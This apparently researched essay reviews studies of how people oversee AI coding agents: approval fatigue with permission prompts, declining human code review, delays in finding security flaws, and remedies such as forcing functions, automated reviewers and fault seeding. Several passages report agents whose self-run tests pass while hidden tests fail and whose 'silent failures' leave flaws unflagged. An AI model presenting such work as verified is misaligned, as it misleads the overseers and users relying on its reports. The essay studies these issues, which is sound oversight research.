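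Collins (2024) pointed out in *Human-AI collaboration* that a company could have reached 85% accuracy by letting the better AI decide alone. Recruiters overruled it often enough to lower accuracy to 74%, so judged by results, they intervened too much. He also noticed that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. They described the better AI as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the worse one as having performed "well" and made "some". Recruiters may have responded to the praise instead of the number. Collins asked for a replication that mixes the descriptions, and expected it to reproduce the difference in time but not the difference in accuracy. Nobody seems to have published one.

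In the first 16 applications without feedback, people with the worse AI spent about 12 seconds longer on each than people with no AI. In the last 16, the difference was about 8 seconds, while the time people took without AI stayed at 20 seconds. This would fit with people relaxing when they stop hearing about mistakes, but practice could also have made them faster. Their accuracy also didn't fall, and the margins of error on both differences are wide. A group that kept getting feedback would have helped show whether the lack of feedback caused the change.

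### When less checking is worth some accuracy

Dell'Acqua also built a mathematical model to explain how a better AI could lead to worse decisions. Each candidate is either good or bad. The AI gives a score s between 0 and 1, which tends to be high for good candidates and low for bad ones, and a number a sets how informative the score is. The density of s is a·s^(a−1) for good candidates and a·(1−s)^(a−1) for bad ones. If half of the candidates are good, then

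chance that the candidate is good = s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1))

The recruiter can follow the score or find out, at a cost C, whether the candidate is good. Checking is worthwhile only if the chance that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C. This is the cost rule from earlier, with a check that never fails and a loss of 1 for a wrong decision.

Suppose C is 0.1. The model then gives these results:

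| AI alone is right | Recruiter checks | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a = 1) | 100% of candidates | 0% |
| 75% (a = 2) | 80% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% (a = 3) | 41% | 1.6% |
| 94% (a = 4) | 20% | 1.1% |

Going from the 75% AI to the 87.5% one raises the error rate by about half, so a better AI can lead to more mistakes. But it also spares the recruiter nearly half of the checks, and the combined loss from checking and mistakes falls from 0.090 to 0.056 per candidate. In this model, people make more mistakes because they are using their time well. Calling them complacent would require a further argument, such as that the losses fall on somebody else.

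The model also assumes that checking always reveals the right answer, but the recruiters in the experiment were right only 72% of the time on their own. Their best strategy with an AI that was right 85% of the time was probably to follow it.

Each recruiter's AI had the same accuracy throughout, so the experiment tests the effect of reliability but not of consistency. None of the modern studies described here varied an AI's accuracy over time. The 1993 comparison between steady and alternating automation produced the most striking result in the older literature, but nobody appears to have repeated it with a coding agent.

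### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked users by default to approve each action. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.) Without the interruption data, the previous finding would look like growing complacency. Anthropic interprets the overall pattern as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving every step and watch for trouble instead.

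The change is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have little need to interrupt it. Turns may also last longer under automatic approval, which leaves more time to interrupt them. And many interruptions have nothing to do with finding a mistake. In about 32% of cases people added missing context or corrections, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had enough to continue without it. The comparison is also between people with different amounts of experience, and those who disliked the agent would have stopped using it before their 750th session.

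According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for permission to act. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness when most requests are harmless, so Anthropic ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

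This is among the clearest signs that people check less after a long run of harmless requests, and the danger was plainly visible. But tired or bored testers would also do worse late in a session. Testers who approved everything without reading may have reached their fiftieth request sooner than careful ones, which would exaggerate the decline. The testers' own code was not at risk. Anthropic was also launching an automatic replacement for manual approval, so it had a reason to publish a result showing that people did poorly.

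The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. So they don't approve everything by habit, and they seem to do some of their checking at the planning stage. But a user may reject a plan because they want a different feature, which doesn't help to find a security hole.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on a software company's records from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of changes each finished per month. They reached that goal after ten months, by which time the company labeled about 90% of changes as AI-written.

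The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewers covered rose from about 19% to 84%.

Those percentages don't account for the growth in volume. By the end of the period, the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 100 | 310 |
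| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| With a person's written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by no person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19 | 260 |

People at this company reviewed more than before, but about nine times as many changes went in without human review. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice the load. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many as before without commenting.

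That pattern fits a shortage of time better than growing trust in AI. If reviewers had relaxed because an AI wrote the code, they should have given AI-written changes less attention than other changes. He and colleagues compared AI-written changes with other changes from the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion. Some of the reduction was also deliberate, because late in the period the company began letting AI approve certain changes.

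Moving checks to an automated reviewer is a loss only if that reviewer finds fewer errors. The share of changes that undid earlier work fell slightly, and in the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects. The measures are of almost no use for detecting hidden errors, because most security flaws take far longer than two weeks to be discovered.

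### Agents' changes in public projects

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 changes that agents proposed to popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no record of a review, and only 16% had a record of a person taking part in one.

However, projects differ a great deal in how much they review anything. Among projects that had changes from both agents and people, human participation was nearly identical, at 30.1% for agents' changes and 30.8% for people's. Most of the 61% therefore seems to reflect which projects use agents heavily.

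In those shared projects, about 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI, such as an order to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on changes written by people. Excluding these and messages to other automated tools, people wrote about 0.43 comments per agent-written change and 0.74 per human-written change. People therefore seem to have evaluated agents' changes less, but the remaining comments include "thanks" as well as serious criticism, and Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. A person can also read a change carefully and approve it without commenting.

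Two other analyses tracked individual reviewers over time. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), reviewers of agents' code left an average of 1.01 comments per review in the first tenth of their experience and 0.79 in the last tenth. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), 400 repeat reviewers approved 30.5% of changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.6% in the second half. The rise was gradual, and four simple measures of the language in their comments didn't change.

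*Habituation at the Gate* treats more approvals and fewer comments, taken together, as a sign that reviewers were putting in less effort. The two would go together anyway, since a reviewer who approves a change has less to ask for. Careful reviewers would also approve more and write less if the agents improved or developers learned to give them more suitable tasks. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to plant flaws in the changes and see whether experienced reviewers miss more of them.

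### What developers count as a check

Developers say they start checking coding agents well before any code exists. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers restricted and configured the agent beforehand, worked on a plan with it, watched it run, and reviewed the result. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this "efficient, not perfect, oversight". One shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

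Some of these stages get little attention. Felder and colleagues, summarizing such interviews, report that developers rarely watched the agent work and sometimes assumed it would follow its plan, so they reviewed less code. One of their own interviewees said they had learned from repeated confirmation requests to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) includes waiting as a separate stage, during which some developers supervise other agents and some do something unrelated.

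A short final review doesn't prove that a developer has checked little, since they may also have read the plan and watched the run. But those checks may miss hidden errors. With the file function, the plan would have described exactly what the developer wanted, and nothing odd would have happened during the run.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most reported less initial trust in AI-written changes than in human-written ones, but a largely similar range of checks. The 239 practitioners surveyed by Rahman, Alam and colleagues in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) said that their effort depended on whether a change was limited in scope, came with evidence that it worked, and had someone accountable for it. Rahman and colleagues also cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of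 review for AI-written code than for human-written code. These findings make general carelessness about AI-written code unlikely, but they don't show whether people check it enough.

### Trust after a failure

If people do relax over time, news of a failure might make them careful again. In *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems* (1992), John Lee and Neville Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurization plant, whose pumps they could leave to automatic control or operate by hand. When a pump developed a fault, participants' trust fell, then gradually recovered. In Lee and Moray's statistical model, trust depended on earlier trust, the plant's current performance and whether there was a fault, so the effect of one bad episode faded over the episodes that followed.

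However, people can keep checking a machine even as their trust in it recovers, as they did in the second spacecraft experiment by Manzey and colleagues. In both experiments, people saw the failure as it happened, while still working with the same machine, so neither experiment tested what people do when they learn of a failure long afterward.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a more lasting response. The project lead had agents both write and review the code, and there was too much of it for anyone to read in full. Failures that exposed a weakness led to new checks and review practices. A permanent check keeps working even when people are no longer alarmed. But this is a single case, and only discovered failures could lead to new checks.

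### Judging an agent without feedback

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback Is Limited*, Zhuoran Lu and Ming Yin (2021) studied how people form an opinion of an AI when they don't learn how often it is right. With no information about a model's performance, people relied on it more if it agreed with them in cases where they felt sure of the answer. The influence of that agreement changed once they learned the model's overall accuracy.

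People can judge an agent's reliability by how often it agrees with them in cases where they are sure of the answer. This is reasonable if those cases resemble the rest, but with a coding agent they may not. A developer can easily tell whether an invoice page looks right, and an agent that gets such things right dozens of times will seem dependable. That record is weak evidence of how well it handles file paths, where agents do much worse.

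A developer can also agree with an agent because both make the same mistake. A developer who has never heard of path traversal may feel certain that checking the first few characters of a path is enough. When the agent writes that check, the developer has a reason to trust the agent more. Feedback months later would have to undo trust that came partly from the error.

Lu and Yin's participants received little or no feedback, while a developer may receive it very late. None of the experiments described here tested feedback delayed by months, so any claim about late feedback must rely on what is known about the delay itself.

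### How long security flaws stay in code

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos et al., 2022) estimated that delay for security flaws in large open-source projects, measuring from a flaw's introduction to its repair. The average was about four years overall, about two in Chromium, and about seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, so a flaw has about the same chance of being found in any given month, however long it has been there.

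With an average of four years, this gives a rough idea of how soon developers could hear about the flaws they accept.

| Time since acceptance | Share of flaws found and fixed |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 6% |
| 6 months | 12% |
| 1 year | 22% |
| 4 years | 63% |

These shares are probably too high for ordinary company code, because many people look for flaws in the projects studied and nobody can measure the lifetime of an undiscovered flaw. On the other hand, people wrote nearly all of that code before coding agents existed, and agents' flaws might be easier to find if they repeat familiar patterns.

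By the time somebody finds the flaw, the developer who accepted it may have left. If developers stay with a team for four years on average and leave at a steady rate, about half of the flaws will still be there when the person who accepted them leaves. Developers who stay may not hear about the flaw either, because whoever repairs the file function needs to know which line is wrong, not who approved it. The project's history may also list the agent's account, or a colleague who later reformatted the file, instead of the developer who approved the line.

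Even when news of an error reaches the right person, it may not change how they see the agent they use now. If a team replaces its agent every six months, at least 88% of the security flaws from any one agent would come to light after the team had stopped using it. A developer who hears that an agent from four years ago mishandled file paths can fairly reply that the current one is better. They might be wrong about file paths in particular, but it isn't careless to discount old evidence about a different system. In the older experiments, by contrast, people had to keep supervising the same machine that had failed.

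So late discovery does little to restore checking, even when everyone behaves sensibly. A developer could still learn about the hazard from it, since two dots in a file path mean the same thing whichever agent wrote the code. This would help a reviewer who lacked the knowledge more than one who had it but didn't use it.

### Whether AI can shorten the delay

AI that searches for security flaws could change these figures. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested could usually recognize the flaws in their own code when asked. If such searches cut a flaw's average lifetime from four years to about five months, about 70% of flaws would be found within six months instead of 12%. Many developers would still be on the same team and using the same agent when the flaws were found.

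That calculation depends on the assumed speed, which a test on code already known to be flawed can't measure. In a real project, an agent has to find the flawed function among thousands of sound ones, and someone has to confirm the report and write the fix.

The average age of the flaws people fix would also be a misleading measure of progress. Suppose a project normally fixes ten flaws a year with an average age of four years. One year, it also fixes 30 ten-year-old flaws found by an AI tool. The average age of the flaws fixed that year rises to 8.5 years, even if the same tool now finds new flaws within weeks. To see whether the delay is shrinking, researchers would have to follow code written in a given month and record how soon its flaws are found.

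Finding errors sooner would help people learn only if they were told about them. If an automated reviewer finds the hole in the file function and has an agent repair it overnight, the company's files are protected, but the developer will see another success the next morning unless someone tells them about the hole.

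## Which remedies work and what they show about the cause

Each of the three views about why people check too little implies that a different remedy should work. If developers have learned to be careless, they should improve when they hear about the errors they missed. If they skip checks that aren't worth their time, they should check more when they have more to gain from checking or more to lose from skipping it. If they don't know what to look for, they need better evidence or help from a reviewer who knows more. These predictions overlap, since a bonus might also make a careless developer more careful, but a remedy that fails a fair trial counts against the view behind it.

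Feedback has worked well so far. Experiencing an aid's failures in training made the Berlin participants more careful about that kind of failure, and the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed more silent defects after seeing their first results.

### Making people answerable

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held some of their 181 participants accountable for how they performed with an automated aid. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than the others, but those accountable for their speed did not improve.

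This fits the view that people check when they think it is worth the effort, because nobody had taught the accountable participants anything new. It also fits the earlier prediction that developers whose company rewards them for finishing tasks will review quickly.

The result did not carry over to the airline pilots whom Mosier and colleagues tried to make more accountable. Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter can't make them feel much more accountable. The researchers later found that pilots who said they felt accountable had double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But conscientious pilots probably feel accountable and double-check anyway, so this doesn't show that an employer can produce the feeling.

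A smaller experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students an aid for telling friends from enemies in simulated combat. Students whose aid was 60% reliable made more errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but the difference disappeared among students who were held accountable for their performance.

In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses that depended on the AI's confidence reduced overreliance and improved decisions, but they also made the work more mentally demanding, and people completed fewer tasks. Such bonuses would be hard to apply to hidden flaws, because an agent can be confident about code with a security hole, and the bonus would then draw people's attention to the wrong places.

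*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested a bonus for accuracy on people checking facts. Those working without AI help were right 68.9% of the time with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The bonus also didn't reduce overreliance among people who had AI help. Perhaps paying them more didn't help because they were already checking as well as they could.

### A second person, an instruction and a prompt

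Many companies require a second person to approve each change. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a test of a similar arrangement, in which 144 students flew a simulated aircraft alone or in pairs. An automated aid announced events and recommended responses, but it missed six events and gave six wrong recommendations. The gauges and map were always right, so anyone who checked them could see these errors.

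Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. Two people watching independently and equally well should have missed only about 10%, because both would have had to overlook the same event. But pairs did no better than people working alone. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, to simulate their other duties, so they may have watched much less than the pilots did. They had the same training as the pilots, so they brought no new knowledge, unlike a security specialist who reviews a web developer's code.

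In a companion study, professional pilots flying in pairs also made these errors. The study had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it couldn't show whether having a second pilot helped.

In the student experiment, Skitka also varied the training. Some students were told that they could verify the aid's recommendations, some that they must, and some also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of each group saw the word "Verify" beside every recommendation.

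| Training | Wrong recommendations followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told that they could verify | 3.84 |
| Told that they must verify | 3.31 |
| Told about the two kinds of error, and that they must verify | 2.59 |

The explanation helped, though it made the briefing slightly longer. The order to verify made no significant difference by itself, and neither did the prompt. None of the remedies reduced the number of events that people missed when the aid gave no recommendation. This is unsurprising for the prompt, which appeared only beside a recommendation.

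A coding agent's user at least has a natural point to check the work, when they accept it. But the developer would not know from the word "Verify" to try a path with two dots. The mention of security that helped Braz and colleagues' reviewers at least named a kind of problem, which a general reminder to be careful does not do.

### Taking the job back for a while

In the flight simulator experiment described earlier, people who had monitored the gauges by hand for ten minutes afterwards caught about twice as many of the automation's failures as people who had not. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) also reported a significant improvement, over three half-hour sessions.

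The remedy took ten minutes out of 90. The researchers also tried a less demanding version, returning the job only to people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard. That worked too, but it requires knowing who has been missing failures. The researchers knew because they had created the failures, whereas a company whose agents leave hidden flaws has no record of them.

It isn't clear why the ten minutes helped. People may have recovered a habit of looking at the gauges, been reminded how often engines malfunction, or welcomed the change. For a developer, the equivalent might be writing some of the file-handling code by hand. This could revive the habit of thinking about what an attacker would type, though not in someone who never had that habit. None of the programming studies described here tried having developers do this. The simulator's failures appeared on a display, so the experiment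 didn't test whether practice helps people find hidden flaws.

### Making people think before they accept

Designers can also build software with a "cognitive forcing function", a feature that makes people engage with a decision before they can follow an AI's advice, for example by making them ask for the advice or wait for it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several such features on people choosing which ingredient to replace to cut a meal's carbohydrates. Other participants either saw the AI's suggestions with simple explanations or worked without AI.

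| | No AI | AI with explanations | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people less likely to follow wrong advice. On meals where the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions with explanations chose correctly 41 percentage points less often than people with no AI, and forcing recovered 19 of those points. But people without AI also chose wrongly on about half of these meals, which reliance on the AI can't explain. The experiment is therefore evidence of both overreliance and limited knowledge.

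But participants rated the system as more complex with forcing (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). Across all the meals, participants with forcing did no better than those who saw only the explanations, probably because they made less use of the AI's good suggestions. When the researchers also counted the choice of a replacement ingredient, the drop in following wrong advice was too small to distinguish from chance.

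A simpler obstacle, having to write a reason for accepting or rejecting each AI suggestion, did better in a recent experiment on plausible-looking flaws. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis and then each received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound. The others included an invented theory with made-up references and an irrelevant data source. The main comparison was between students who had to write reasons and students who only chose which suggestions to accept.

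Students accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions when they didn't have to give reasons and 41% when they did. They accepted 81% of the sound suggestions when reasons weren't required and 86% when they were, so writing reasons made students more selective without making them reject more sound suggestions. These flaws are fairly similar to hidden errors in code, since nothing failed and no warning appeared when a student accepted a made-up reference.

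However, many of the students' written reasons were superficial, and some showed gaps in their knowledge of the subject. A developer who had to justify accepting the file function might sincerely write that it opens files in the right folder, refuses others and passes its tests. Jarmak warns that nobody has established that such obstacles work in software review, and that they may teach reviewers to enter meaningless text. The students wrote only eight reasons in one class, so their answers don't show what a developer would write after hundreds.

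Agents often present a plan before they start. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried to make people think harder about such plans. Their 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which had a planted error such as a missing step. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

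People who got the questions about assumptions accepted flawed work significantly less often than people who got the what-if questions. But neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions, which is the comparison that matters for deciding whether to add either kind of question. The researchers still conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, without adding to the mental load.

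A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, reversed the raw data's ranking of the four groups. The questions about assumptions were now associated with 55% lower odds of a correct judgment than no questions at all. Tasks with errors, which were harder in the raw data, also appeared easier. The simplest explanation would be that the analysis swapped the codes for right and wrong judgments, in which case it would favor the assumptions questions. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is poor evidence either way.

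### Showing what the tests left out

If people lack evidence, a tool could show it to them. In another experiment in the NASA report, Skitka described an aircraft emergency to 70 students. The computer indicated that one engine was on fire, while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students knew how reliable each source was, for example 50% for the computer and 80% for the gauges, and generally followed the more reliable one. On average, they didn't favor the computer. Skitka concluded that people who follow bad automated advice usually haven't looked at the other evidence, rather than looked at it and discounted it.

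The Berlin experiments complicate that conclusion, because some participants opened the contradicting readings and followed the aid anyway. Skitka's students had an easier task because the description explained what the gauges meant. A similar display for code might still help by telling the developer in plain words what nobody has tried.

Showing people that an agent's own tests passed does little to expose its errors. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to the same software in stages, and the researchers graded each stage with hidden tests. When an agent finished with its own tests passing, the work passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time, or 24.5% if the previous stage had failed. Among attempts at the same stage, the average pass rate on the hidden tests was 52.9% when the agent's last test run had passed and 47.9% when it had failed, so the agent's own result was almost no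 guide to whether its work was correct.

Some agents had written tests for every listed requirement and still missed what the specification asked for. A tool that ticks off requirements could therefore mislead people. For the file function, a more useful display would list the actual cases:

- opened a file inside the folder: tested
- refused a file elsewhere on the server: tested
- path containing two dots: not tested
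- symbolic link leading out of the folder: not tested

Someone who knows the hazards has to write the list of tested cases, but the developer reading it doesn't need to know them in advance. If reviewers with the list caught a flaw that equally attentive reviewers without it missed, that would be good evidence that lack of knowledge was the problem. The closest thing to this list is the seven-item checklist that Braz and colleagues tested, which didn't help reviewers significantly more than a mention of security did. But the checklist asked reviewers to find the answers themselves, whereas this list would report which cases had already been tested.

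*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 170 silent failures in 1,030 runs by agents repairing code. It did not test whether targeted checks would reduce them, leaving that to future work. None of the human studies described here has tested a display of untested cases either.

### A separate automated reviewer

An automated reviewer can look for flaws that the developer doesn't know about. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked when a weaker AI model can judge a stronger agent's work. The agents' fixes looked plausible but sometimes left out required behavior, so the study tested reviewers on hidden flaws, though none of the reviewers were human.

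When the AI reviewers received organized but unchecked evidence, they caught more defects but also rejected more good work. When the researchers then supplied results from the project's official tests, five of the six reviewers improved on both counts over 122 new cases, and two judged every case correctly. Larger models weren't consistently better reviewers.

The official test results nearly give away the answer, because the researchers also used those tests to judge the fixes. They present this as an upper limit on what evidence could achieve. A real team doesn't have the official tests, so the researchers also tried generated tests that fail on the old code, since a test that passed before the fix can't show that the fix did anything. The main obstacle is still producing checks as reliable as the official ones.

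How much time false alarms waste depends on how rare flaws are. Suppose 40 of 1,000 changes have a hidden flaw, and an automated reviewer flags 70% of those along with 10% of the sound changes. It flags 28 flawed changes and 96 sound ones, so about 23% of flagged changes are flawed. If each human review takes 20 minutes and catches 40% of flaws, as in the earlier example, people who review only flagged changes spend just under four hours per flaw found, compared with 21 hours if they review every change.

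The remaining 876 changes still contain 12 flaws, and people may feel reassured about these changes because they weren't flagged, as the mammogram specialists seem to have been. Kamalı and colleagues also cite a finding that reviewers with AI help raise more minor issues but find no more serious defects. For example, a reviewer can spend the morning on variable names and feel thorough without ever checking the file path.

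### Planting known flaws

A company can estimate how many flaws its reviewers miss by planting some and counting how many they find. Programmers call this fault seeding, and Harlan Mills proposed it in the early 1970s. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by releasing marked fish and counting how many turn up in the next catch.

Suppose a team plants ten known flaws in a body of code. Reviewers find four of them, along with six real flaws. If they find real flaws at the same rate, then

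real flaws in total = real flaws found ÷ share of planted flaws found = 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15

and nine real flaws remain. But ten planted flaws give only a rough idea of the detection rate. The 95% interval for 4 out of 10 runs from about 12% to 74%, which leaves a wide range of totals.

| True detection rate | Real flaws in total | Still unfound |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | about 8 | 2 |
| 40% | 15 | 9 |
| 12% | about 49 | 43 |

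Even this range is too narrow, because luck also affects how many real flaws the reviewers find. If a company planted 100 flaws and reviewers found 40, it could estimate the detection rate much more precisely, but the reviewers would soon notice that the code was very unusual. The company could instead plant one flaw a week for each of 20 developers. After ten weeks, it would know the team's detection rate to within about seven percentage points, but it would have only ten observations per person, far too few to rank anyone.

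The calculation also assumes that planted and real flaws are equally hard to find. When nobody mentioned security to the reviewers of Braz and colleagues' vacation code, 65% found the SQL injection and 21% found the negative number. If a team planted flaws as easy to find as the SQL injection in code that had 29 real flaws as hard to find as the negative number, reviewers would find about six of the real ones. The team would divide six by 0.65, estimate that there were nine in total, and conclude that three were left, when 23 were. People can plant only flaws they have thought of, so this kind of mistake is likely. Putting back flaws that an earlier review missed would be fairer, though somebody eventually found those too.

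Seeding can also give people the feedback they don't get when errors stay hidden. A developer who approves a planted flaw can hear about it the next day instead of four years later. In airport security, for example, software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and soon afterward tells the screener whether they caught it.

Laboratory research on searching for rare targets gives some reason to expect this to help. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that people miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. Several remedies failed, but a short period with frequent targets and full feedback worked. Afterward, people kept missing fewer targets even when these became rare again and the feedback stopped. The researchers explained the misses by how readily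 people reported a target rather than how well they could see one, so screeners who catch more guns this way may also stop more harmless bags. Participants also knew what they were looking for, which many code reviewers do not.

A security hole planted in code becomes a real one if it reaches customers, unlike the planted bomb an airport screener sees, which is only a picture. A team would therefore have to plant flaws in a separate copy of the code, keep a list of them, and block any release that still contained one. These precautions are more urgent with agents, because agents tend to repeat flaws in the code around them. A planted flaw that stays in the shared code for a few days could lead an agent to write another that isn't on the list.

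Reviewers may also learn to spot only the kinds of flaw the team plants, as Bahner and colleagues' participants learned only about missed alarms. A developer who has caught six planted path traversals may be no better at noticing a password in a log file. Varying the flaws would help, as would measuring success on a kind the team has never planted.

If a company plants flaws, reports each miss and rewards people for catching them, it changes feedback, incentives and knowledge at once. The combination may be good practice, but a higher detection rate wouldn't reveal the cause. An experiment could separate the possible causes by planting the same flaws for everyone and randomly choosing who hears about their misses, who earns a bonus for catches, and who gets a short lesson on the hazard.
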